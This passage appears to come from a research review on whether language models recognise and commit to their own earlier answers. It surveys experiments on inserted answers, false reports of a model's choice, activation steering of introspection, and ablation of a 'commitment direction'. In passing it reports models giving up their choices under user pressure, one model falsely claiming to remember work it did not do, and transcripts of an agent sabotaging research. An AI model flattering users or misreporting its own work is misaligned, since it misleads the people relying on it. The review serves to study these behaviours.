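ownership effect = ½ × [(s_A(a) − s_A(b)) − (s_B(a) − s_B(b))]

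Suppose model A's replies shift A by 1.4 and B by 0.9, while model B's replies shift A by 1.0 and B by 0.7. A's replies are evidently more persuasive, since they shift both models more. Their advantage is 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B. The ownership effect is half the difference between those advantages, or 0.1, so most of A's apparent favouritism towards its own replies reflects how persuasive they are.

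The researcher would then repeat the experiment with the same replies credited to someone else. The result would depend on whether the model commits to its earlier answers or only continues the text.

| Earlier reply | Any text has the same pull | The character stands by its lines | The network holds to what it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wording, own turn | Strong | Strong | Strongest |
| Other model's wording, own turn | Strong | Strong | Weaker |
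| Own wording, credited to someone else | Strong | Weak | Some extra pull remains |
| Other model's wording, credited to someone else | Strong | Weak | Weakest |

The results so far favour the third column over the second, but they don't distinguish the third from the fourth. Even a match with the fourth column wouldn't fully rule out the simulator reading. A defender could say that an unfamiliar style lowers the probability the network gives to the assistant being the speaker, and that this weakens the reply's influence. Running the base versions of both models on the same replies would help show whether post-training caused the effect.

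It would also be worth asking the models afterwards, as Wang and colleagues do, whether they noticed that some replies were not theirs, because a model might hold less firmly to wording that isn't its own without being able to identify it as such.

There appears to be no published experiment that makes this matched comparison on a model released in 2026, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Anyone with two open-weight models and their base versions could run one with little difficulty, and *Who Flips?* already includes several open-weight models from this year.

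## Can a model tell an inserted answer from its own?

An experimenter can test this by inserting an answer that the model would never give into the assistant turn. A system that only continues the text would be expected to defend the answer without noticing anything odd, because it treats inserted words the same as its own. A model that disowns the answer must have something to compare it with, such as a prediction of what it would have said. It then has some record of its own position besides the words in its turn.

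People often fail this test, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers asked people to choose between pairs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker for moral and political opinions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

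Wu ran a version with 50 online workers, who picked the better AI reply from each of 20 pairs, as people do when they supply training data for chat assistants. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of these swaps. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

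These people had read both replies and formed a view, so failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that they had none. In 34.5% of the justifications, the participant didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen, so the original choice still had some influence. Similarly, if a model disowns an inserted answer, that is fairly good evidence that it has a position of its own, but accepting one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

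### A false report of the model's choice

Wu also tested fifteen models from eight companies. Each model picked the better reply in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next user message calmly misstated the choice. If the model had picked B, for example, the user wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the misstatement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

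In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected the false report in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it had picked B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After the user spoke as if it had preferred A, it described A as focused, clear and relevant, and found fault with B.

The comparison with people is uneven because the models' earlier choices were still in the context, while the workers couldn't look up what they had chosen. Wu concludes that the models were matching text, with no real monitoring of themselves. But the transcript is the only memory a stateless model has, and using it is as legitimate as a person checking her diary before answering. The experiment shows that most models follow their own transcript over a user's mistaken account of it, but not whether they could identify their own view if the transcript were wrong.

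The amount of text in the first answer matters for some models. In another condition, the models gave only a letter as their first answer, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still rejected nearly every false report. The letter was still in the conversation and contradicted the user, so the models that accepted the report either discounted the letter or did not read it carefully. They were also more likely to accept the report when their original preference was weak.

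Wu's last condition tested whether models stand by their choice under pressure. The user described the choice correctly, but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of abandoning the choice was 91.4%. The other two models were left out because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false report. Models that reliably corrected a user who misstated their choice abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it.

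If a committed model is harder to sway than one that hasn't answered yet, this looks like very little commitment. But Wu didn't apply the same pressure to models that had made no choice. If those models would side with the user 99% of the time, the earlier choice still had some effect. Kumaran and colleagues made that comparison by hiding the first answer, and found that seeing it helped most of their models withstand disagreement but hardly helped GPT-4o. Many of Wu's pairs were also probably close to ties, where a model gives up little by conceding, since the 50 workers agreed with the dataset's own preference labels only 56.1% of the time.

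### Asking whose text it was

To copy the human experiment properly, a researcher has to alter the transcript, as Wang and colleagues did when they inserted opinions. They began with 1,527 either-or questions about trivial matters, such as whether a wildflower garden is better than a manicured lawn. For each model, they kept only the questions on which its preferences were stable, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for each of the seven other models.

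In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, on instructions to argue for a particular option, so the words were in something like its own style. The researchers placed this text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or in a whole past reply, and let the model continue. Then they asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and it had to answer immediately with "me" or "not me". This measures detection, a model's ability to say, when asked, that an earlier answer was not its own.

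When the inserted text went against its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged about a third of the insertions in its reasoning and at the start of its reply, but only 9% of the inserted whole past replies. It never flagged text it had produced in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at spotting insertions. It flagged 89% of those in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its reply, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of genuine text. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) flagged almost nothing.

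The figures for reasoning are harder to interpret. Providers of closed models don't let outsiders write text into the hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible reasoning section in the reply instead, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces for a casual question. When they let the model explain why it had flagged such a text, 97% of its explanations mentioned the odd structure. These explanations don't prove the cause, but the model may well have reacted to the format more than to the words.

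Whether a model should suspect that an answer was inserted depends partly on how often insertions happen. Suppose a model gives its less usual answer 5% of the time, and experimenters insert that answer in 1% of conversations. In 10,000 conversations, 100 will contain the inserted answer, and about 495 will contain the same answer from the model itself. The chance that such an answer was inserted is only 17%, so it is sensible for the model to say the answer is its own. If experimenters edit half of all conversations, the chance is 95%. A model that never mentions inserted text in ordinary use may therefore be judging the odds correctly.

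Wang and colleagues raised the possibility of tampering in their question, so the low rates are harder to excuse. But Opus 4.5's answers changed with the wording, roughly as this arithmetic suggests they should. It detected fewer insertions when the question didn't mention them. When the system prompt warned that some of its text might not be its own, its detection of opposing insertions rose by 24 to 28 percentage points. It also did much better when the researchers let it reason before answering, or told it what signs to look for. With the most helpful wording, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Detection thus depends partly on how much weight the model gives to the possibility of insertion, and a low rate on one question doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

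### Going back without noticing

After a reply favouring an open-plan office was inserted as its own, Opus 4.5 was asked to settle on one answer and chose a private nook, as it usually does. It said its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially", although it had never given that answer. Unlike the people in the choice-blindness experiments, who defended choices they hadn't made, the model apologised for one.

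Wang and colleagues call a move away from the inserted answer "resistance", whether or not the model detects the insertion. Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across all the models, kinds of insertion and directions, with a correlation of 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Opus 4.5 also sometimes detected an insertion without resisting it, or resisted one without detecting it. The table gives the share of trials in which this happened when the inserted text opposed its preference.

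| Where the text was | Flagged it but followed it | Went back without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| A whole past reply | 4% | 28% |

When the inserted text was an unfinished opening, Opus 4.5 often completed the argument and then disowned it when asked. After a whole inserted reply, it could answer in a fresh turn, and it was much more likely to return to its usual opinion while accepting the inserted reply as its own. It did this in 28% of trials with a whole reply and flagged the reply in another 9%. In the remaining 63% or so, it accepted the inserted opinion and kept to it.

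A model can resist an inserted answer without recognising that it didn't write it. The user's last message in effect asks the question again, and a strong enough preference outweighs the inserted reply. Suppose a model favours wildflowers over lawns 98% of the time, a log-odds of 3.9, and an inserted reply in favour of lawns lowers this by 2.5. The log-odds are then 1.4, so the model still has an 80% chance of choosing wildflowers. On a question where the model gives its usual answer only 75% of the time, the same shift reduces that to 20%.

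If that is right, resistance should rise with the strength of the standing disposition, but detection need not rise. Wang and colleagues checked this by sorting questions by how consistently Opus 4.5 had answered the seven rewordings. Resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed about the same.

A further test used 331 questions on which models have firmer views, about ethics and about statements such as wanting more power. In its reasoning, Opus 4.5 moved away from 86.8% of the inserted answers that opposed its own, compared with 48.7% for the trivial questions. Yet it was worse at detecting the insertions, and barely better than guessing. In one case, an inserted reply said it was wrong to wake a niece for school because children need their sleep. Opus 4.5 gave the opposite verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Almost none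 of its replies to these questions suggested that someone else had written the text.

This behaviour is some evidence against commitment, because the model can take an inserted reply for its own and still drop it in the next message. The simulator reading easily explains both the return to the usual answer and the apology, because the character the network portrays usually prefers wildflowers, and people who have just changed their minds normally give a reason for their earlier view.

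The closest human parallel is the people who gave reasons for their original choice without noticing the swap. Like the model, they were guided by a preference that they didn't use to check the record. The model's task is harder in one respect, because it has no memory of choosing and must infer from its own tendencies and the look of the text whether it would have written the answer.

### Style, success and stray formatting

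Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted passages while keeping the argument and the opinion the same. For Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a 20% chance of detection to about 54%. The effect was slightly larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, which otherwise detected very little. The change of style didn't affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash, but that model was more likely to flag an opinion it didn't share. Across all the models, the rewording made essentially no difference to resistance.

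The effect also works in reverse, as Opus 4.5 rarely detected insertions that closely imitated its ordinary style. When it wrote the inserted text itself, with five of its ordinary replies as a guide, it detected only 6% of the insertions in its reasoning and none of the others, although the inserted text still contained arguments against its preference.

At the other extreme, the researchers had the passages rewritten as pirate talk, in all capitals, and in a babyish internet slang full of stutters. Sonnet 4.5 classified nearly all of them as not its own. Gemma 3 27B classified 99% of the all-capitals passages as its own, but 95.7% of the baby talk as not its own. DeepSeek V3 classified every pirate passage as its own. So at least Gemma can notice style, and a low score on the ordinary passages means that their style was too close to its own.

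These experiments used short texts about trivial choices. Wang and colleagues also gave each model longer transcripts, some its own and some from other models, and asked who had written them. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model correctly identified its own transcripts and how often it correctly identified the others as not its own. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Programming tasks | Everyday chats |
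|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 49.5% |

A model that could reliably recognize its own text should do well in both columns, and none of these did. The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Opus 4.6 rose to 86.3% on the programming tasks when it was told how insertion works and what to look for. Most models scored close to chance when the question didn't mention that text might have come from elsewhere.

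Some of the scores reflect clues unrelated to authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything in the programming tasks, including most of its own successful work.

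Formatting was another clue. The researchers' software had added tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. The models could see these tags, but people reading the transcripts couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for saying that the text wasn't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on everyday chats, and by a smaller amount in the opposite direction on the programming tasks.

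A transcript's content can mislead in the same way. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. It may have recognised that another model had written them, or it may have judged that it wouldn't behave like that. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 behaving so badly for comparison.

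One experiment replaced one assistant message in each of 198 existing conversations with a message from another source, then asked 14 models how likely it was that the message didn't belong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, Opus 4.5 scored 0.75, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.43. None of the models had written the original messages, so a high score is little evidence that a model recognises its own writing. It shows that the model can spot a message that doesn't match the ones around it, which a good human editor could also do.

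Models almost never used this ability unprompted. When asked only to continue the altered conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, an assistant message discussed software instead. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 was certain that the message didn't belong, but when told to continue the conversation, it ignored the message and returned to the original subject.

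Newer models may be better at detecting inserted answers, but the evidence is mixed. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the newest models in the study, scored higher on the altered conversations than older models from the same companies, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.52) and GPT-4o-mini (0.36). But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.59) scored lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.66). Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 have since had several successors. Anthropic's later models don't accept an unfinished assistant turn, so experimenters can insert only whole past replies with them, and those were the hardest for Opus 4.5 to detect.

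### What the model was about to say

An outside reader could use all of these clues, because they are in the text. A model might also be able to use its own predictions, which the reader can't see. The network computes a prediction of each word in its turn before that word appears, and its later states can draw on the states that hold the prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models use these predictions.

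Models read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind. The experimenter replaced each reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually called it an accident, which was correct, but they could have reached that answer by rereading the sentence and seeing that the word was unrelated to it.

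So Lindsey changed the model's internal states and left the text alone. To get a pattern that stood for bread, the experimenter recorded the states of the network when a user had just asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average states for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the states at the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted "bread" as its own and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. (In that case it went on to admit that the reason sounded bizarre. In another example, with a more plausible reason, it was confident.)

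Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word significantly less often when the matching pattern was present. The pattern had no similar effect when Lindsey added it only at the question that followed the inserted word. Because any disturbance to the network might make the model more likely to accept the word, Lindsey also tried patterns for unrelated words and counted only the reduction beyond what those produced.

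Lindsey presents the results as curves over different layers and strengths, not as a single success rate. The effect was strongest when the pattern was inserted slightly past the middle of the network. The test covered nine Claude models, all older than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reduction, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Wu quotes a 20% success rate from the same work, but it comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the model that a researcher might be adding a "thought" to its network and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought about 20% of the time, and in 100 trials without an added thought it never claimed to notice one.

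In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test of added thoughts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models detected an added thought far more often than they identified it. At the best layer for each, Qwen noticed a thought in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three times out of four, whatever the researchers had added. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content. They cite a conflicting study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, but argue that it doesn't distinguish recognising a concept from merely being pushed toward talking about it.

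The answers to Lederman and Mahowald's control questions are a reason for caution about this whole kind of experiment. At some settings, the models were as likely to report an added thought in another model as in themselves. Even at a setting where that didn't happen, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was putting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it noticed real additions, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. But a yes from a model with altered internal states is poor evidence on its own.

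The inserted-word test is less exposed to these objections, which Lederman and Mahowald don't apply to it. The model only had to judge a word already in the text, without naming anything. A vague sense that something was wrong could explain why it normally disowned "bread", but not why a pattern for bread made it accept the word when patterns for other words had less effect. The sensitivity to wording is a more serious worry, because Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, which Lindsey lists as a limitation.

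The inserted-word result can also be interpreted more simply. With the pattern in place, the network's states at the sentence were related to bread, so the model could have judged afresh that "bread" was a likely reply, without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey tested whether models could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly even if its interpretation of the sentence has changed. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between judging afresh and looking up a stored prediction.

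On either interpretation, the model checks how likely the word was. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares the words in the assistant's turn with the network's earlier predictions, and points out that knowing whether a passage has been surprising so far would help predict text in general. A simulator could use such a check too. The prediction the model formed before the answer appeared may therefore be a record of its own position after all. But the network computes this record from the text, so any copy of the model given the same text would have it too.

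A model that checks whether an answer is its own by how likely it was to give it will sometimes be wrong, because models don't always give their likely answers. If a model favours indie games 95% of the time, one run in twenty will produce blockbusters, and the check would make the model doubt an answer it had really given. When the model has no settled answer, as with the secret numbers, the check gives it almost nothing to go on, and a number typed by an experimenter should look as much its own as one it picked. Researchers could test this by collecting unlikely answers that a model really produced and asking whether it meant them. If it disowned these as often as the same answers typed by someone else, it would be recognising what is typical of it, not what it had done.

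## What an earlier answer changes inside the network

Armstrong traced what one earlier word does inside a model by comparing two conversations that differed in only one token, the Yes or No he inserted after the first question. Identical text puts the network in identical states, so any difference in the answer to the second question had to start at that token.

The questions covered 120 subjects: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as judges and landlords. Armstrong wrote six questions for each kind of subject. For foods, he asked whether the food is a fruit, a vegetable, a nut, healthy, sweet or a snack. For each subject, he paired every question with every other in both orders, which gave 30 ordered pairs, or 3,600 in all. The system prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The 22 models came from the Qwen,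 Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. Three were base models and 19 were post-trained, and none of the 22 was newer than mid-2025.

Here are some invented figures for one pair.

| What comes before "Would you call a tomato a vegetable?" | Probability of Yes | Log-odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 0.8 |
| "Would you call a tomato a fruit?" answered Yes | 38% | −0.5 |
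| "Would you call a tomato a fruit?" answered No | 83% | 1.6 |

The coupling is −0.5 − 1.6 = −2.1. A negative value is reasonable, since people who call a tomato a fruit often deny that it is a vegetable.

In 18 of the 19 post-trained models, changing the first answer moved the probability of Yes on the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it moved by 71 points, and the coupling was positive for every pair. That model probably just repeats its last answer most of the time.

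### The state at the answer

At each layer, Armstrong recorded the internal state (the list of numbers) at the answer token in both conversations and subtracted one from the other:

commitment direction = state at the answer Yes − state at the answer No

Suppose the lists had only three numbers instead of thousands. If the state at Yes is (2, 5, 1.5) and the state at No is (−1, 1, 1), subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4, 0.5), which Armstrong calls the commitment direction. The subtraction alone doesn't show that this direction represents commitment, because it includes every difference between the two words in that position, including their plain meaning.

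Armstrong could calculate each question's direction before the second question appeared. He compared the two directions in each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point opposite ways. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model, and was generally higher in larger post-trained models.

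Similar questions might simply have similar directions, so he also adjusted for similarity in the questions' wording and in the network's states just before each answer. This lowered the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.68. In ten of twelve networks with random parameters, the correlation was close to zero, so the pattern comes from training.

### Removing one direction

The commitment directions of different questions overlap a good deal. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction for each model, then removed it from the network's states to see how much of the coupling would remain.

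Removing a direction means setting how far a state lies along it to a fixed value. In the three-number example, suppose the shared direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state at Yes lies 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 along it, and the state at No lies 0.2 along it. Setting both values to 2.2 changes the state at Yes to (0.2, 2.6, 1.5) and the state at No to (0.2, 2.6, 1). The two states then differ only by 0.5 in the last number. Armstrong used the average over ordinary text as the fixed value, to keep the states within their usual range.

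He removed the direction at every token, across the layers where later parts of the text pick up information from the answer. He calculated the direction from half of the subjects and measured the effect on the other half, to avoid fitting it to the cases he tested it on.

Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, at every level of confidence in the second answer. In the tomato example, if 10% remained, the coupling would shrink from −2.1 to about −0.2. Removing a random direction from the post-trained models left between 75% and 106% of the coupling. Armstrong didn't test random directions on the base models.

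This result is informative because one direction out of thousands was enough, and because it worked across topics. Part of it was expected, since an earlier answer can't affect the next one if the network has lost the information about whether it was Yes or No. In another test, he added the Yes-minus-No difference to the No conversation at a single layer. Nearly all of the effect came from the part of that difference that the question shared with questions about other kinds of subject. The part specific to the question carried at most 16% of the coupling. So the network seems to pass on something closer to "the last answer was Yes" than to "a tomato is a fruit".

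Another possible reason the coupling disappeared is that Armstrong also removed the direction where the model was about to give its second answer, which may have weakened its ability to express a Yes or No at all. When he removed it only at the earlier answer, in one layer, between 16% and 88% of the coupling remained. His explanation, that later tokens had already picked up part of the information by that layer, is plausible. The best way to check for a general weakening is to remove the direction when there is no earlier answer and see whether the model still answers questions as before.

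With the direction removed, 16 of the 19 post-trained models kept the same answer to at least 90% of questions asked alone. But Qwen2.5-0.5B kept only 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. In the two Qwen3 models, the log-odds moved by 10.8 and 8.6 on average, nearly their typical distance from an even chance. These conversations contained no earlier answer, so the direction must do something besides record one. Armstrong concludes that it carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

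Those figures come from a version of the removal that skips the first token of the text. Many networks keep unusually large internal values at that token, and later layers rely on them. When Armstrong removed the direction there too, Gemma-2-27B became about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity (roughly, how many next words the model is choosing between). Skipping the first token limited the increase in perplexity to 10% for Gemma-2-27B and at most 1.3% for the other 18 post-trained models.

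The parts of the network that use the direction vary much more from model to model than the direction does. In the base models and the smallest post-trained ones, the ten most important attention heads accounted for all of the coupling. In the models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%. A method that finds and disables a few "commitment heads" in a small model would therefore probably miss most of the effect in a large one.

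### When a Yes leads to a No

If models simply leaned toward their earlier answers, most couplings would be positive. In 15 of the 19 post-trained models, fewer than half were.

Consistency explains some of these reversals, as with the tomato. Similarly, a model that says an animal is dangerous should be less likely to say it is a good pet. Among the questions about social groups, "overpaid" arguably counts against each of the other five qualities, which accounts for 10 of the 30 ordered pairs. But even a generous count of such cases across all the subjects comes to less than half of the pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of pairs had positive coupling, so an earlier Yes must often have made the model less likely to give a second Yes that would have been consistent with the first.

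Neither reading easily explains this. A speaker committed to the view that judges are honest should be more likely to call them trustworthy, and a good predictor of human text should also make that answer more likely. The two-speaker calculation allows negative coupling only if people who say Yes to one question tend to say No to the other, which is hard to believe for so many ordinary pairs. A model might have learned to vary its answers because lists of yes/no questions usually have a mix of Yes and No answers, though that is only a guess.

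To find what determines the sign of the coupling, Armstrong next added a step of fixed size along the shared direction, as if the earlier answer had been more like a Yes, and recorded which way the second answer moved. This movement predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models he measured. How strongly the first question's answer registered along the direction predicted it poorly or not at all. So the sign depends mainly on the question being asked now. Committing to a position or predicting a coherent speaker would require the network to compare the new question with what the earlier answer claimed, and much of the effect seems cruder than that. The evidence is correlational, however, and the similarity between the two questions' directions also predicts the coupling, so the earlier question has some influence too.

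Post-training made reversals more common in all three families where Armstrong could compare a base model with its post-trained version.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that moved opposite to the added step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
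| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later post-trained release | 12% | 96% |

The models in the last two rows of the table share a base model, so different post-training can produce very different amounts of reversal. Turning a model into an assistant therefore probably has no standard effect on how the network treats its earlier answers. Armstrong also warns that in some models the share of reversed questions varied between groups of subjects.

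On the simulator reading, coupling should shrink after post-training, because there is then much less uncertainty about who is speaking. The results in the table are mixed. Changing the first answer moved the probability of Yes by 15 points in the base Mistral model and 9 points in the post-trained one, as predicted. The shift was 9 points in both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen3-4B it rose from 7 points to 17 after post-training. The test isn't clean, because the survey prompt has the model answer as a randomly selected adult, which leaves the speaker's identity very uncertain even if the model has a well-defined assistant character.

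Armstrong therefore repeated some of the tests on six models with a prompt that described a helpful assistant. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%, and the ten attention heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the second answer in the opposite direction. The share of positive pairs also rose from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 33% in Llama-3.1-8B, but changed by only about three percentage points in the two Gemma models and Mistral.

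The reversal in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 counts against the idea that the network itself is committed to whatever it has said, since such a commitment should not reverse just because the prompt describes a different speaker. The commitment could still belong to the character, with the assistant tending to agree with its earlier answers and the survey respondent tending not to. But only one small model out of six showed a complete reversal, and the characters differed in more than consistency. An assistant may interpret "Is chess a sport?" as a request for a fact, while a survey respondent gives an opinion.

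A run of earlier answers may work differently from a single one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) placed 5 to 50 made-up exchanges before a yes/no judgement, with 90% of the earlier answers the same. The 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, judged code, online comments and meals. On average, their verdicts shifted about five percentage points toward the more common answer, and five exchanges had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model wavered when asked without any history. Two problems weaken the evidence, despite the roughly 84,000 calls. About 7% of the replies could not be classified as yes or no, and under the least favourable assumption about them the effect almost vanishes. The average is also printed with a minus sign, which by the paper's definition would mean a shift away from the history, though the text consistently describes a shift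 toward it.

### The same Yes from another speaker

Armstrong attributed every first answer to the model, so testing whether the model treats an answer as its own would require a control that puts the same word in the user's turn. After "Would you call a tomato a fruit?", "Yes" would appear between assistant-turn markers in one conversation and between user-turn markers in another. A researcher would repeat this with "No" and calculate the coupling for each speaker.

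Suppose the tomato pair has a coupling of −2.1 when the model appears to have answered and −1.5 when the user has. Then 71% of the effect remains when the speaker changes, and at most 29% could be due to the answer being the model's own. If the user's answers had the full effect, "commitment" would be a poor name for the direction. A user's Yes might also produce the same shared direction even if it had a smaller effect, so that is worth checking separately.

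A model may follow the user's Yes because it tends to agree with users, as with the user-supplied essays about Putin. A further version could attribute the Yes to another survey respondent. The coupling might well fall in that version, since Gemma ignored a first answer credited to another model in the experiment on city latitudes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have already changed the speaker of a message in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, though not to measure coupling. They put the same message in an assistant turn, a user turn or a system prompt, changing only the markers, and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the user and system versions had similar states, while the assistant version differed from both. They call this difference a self-index. It shows only where the message appears in the transcript, not whether the model wrote it.

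Only seven of the models could say which messages were theirs, and all seven had a self-index. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, said "you" with a probability of 0.77 when asked who wrote a message in its own turn, and at most 0.07 for messages elsewhere. Li and colleagues edited six of the models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most and gave the assistant version the user version's values. In every case, the model then claimed its own message at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made the models claim a user's message, although the effect was small in some of them. After the edits, the models could still answer questions about the message's content.

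The self-index can also affect behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message claimed to have set the secret number. The model was supposed to invite a guess if that message was in its own turn, and to guess if it was in the user's turn. In the five setups where the game worked properly, at least one of the edits changed the model's role as expected.

Commitment to an earlier answer would need a signal like the self-index, because the network has to distinguish its own Yes from someone else's. The obvious next experiment is to edit the self-index at the earlier answer and measure the coupling again. If the coupling falls to the level measured for a user's Yes, the network was giving the answer extra weight because it was in the model's own turn. The 12 models without a detectable self-index may not give their own answers this extra weight. A fall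 in coupling would not show whether the network itself is committed or only the character it plays.

### A test borrowed from quantum models

Armstrong compares two answers to the same later question. Another approach is to ask two questions in both orders and compare the whole pattern of answers. Psychologists have long known that question order affects people's survey answers. In a September 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

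A less obvious regularity lies underneath. The proportion of people who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The QQ (quantum question) equality states that this proportion should be the same in both orders:

q = probability that the answers differ when A comes first − probability that they differ when B comes first = 0

The equality follows from a model of judgement that uses mathematics from quantum physics but does not assume that brains are quantum devices. In this model, answering a question changes the respondent's state, and the next question acts on the changed state. The equality has no adjustable parameters and holds closely in 72 sets of human data.

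*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) shows that the equality also holds for a much simpler respondent. Suppose someone would say Yes to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.4 if each question came first. On the second question, this person repeats the previous answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers as usual. When B comes second, the probability of a Yes to B rises from 0.4 to 0.52. When A comes second, the probability of a Yes to A falls from 0.8 to 0.68. Order changes both probabilities, but the two answers differ 39.2% of the time in either order, so q is 0.

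Now suppose the person repeats a Yes 40% of the time but a No only 10% of the time. The answers differ 36% of the time when A comes first and 48% when B does, so q is −0.12 and the equality fails. Both versions of this respondent stick to earlier answers, but only the first passes the test, and neither result shows who gave the earlier answers.

Passing the test doesn't show that a respondent follows the quantum model, because simple repetition can pass too. Failing rules out the standard version of the quantum model, in which each answer leaves the respondent in a definite state, but not more general versions. It also rules out a respondent who repeats Yes and No equally often in both orders. It doesn't rule out a habit of repeating earlier answers, commitment to them, or ordinary text prediction.

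Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that reversed most often in Armstrong's study. He used 18 pairs of questions, some from real surveys. For each order, he inserted each possible first answer in the assistant turn, measured the probabilities of each second answer, and weighted them by how likely the model was to give that first answer. With a tolerance of 0.02, thirteen pairs failed the equality and five passed.

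A more basic problem with the measurements was that in 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points Kang measured. When asked to answer as an average American in the year of the survey, it still did so in 7 of 8 pairs. A model that is nearly certain of everything may pass because its answers never change, or fail badly because one answer flips completely when the order changes. Neither outcome resembles a population in which some people say Yes and others No.

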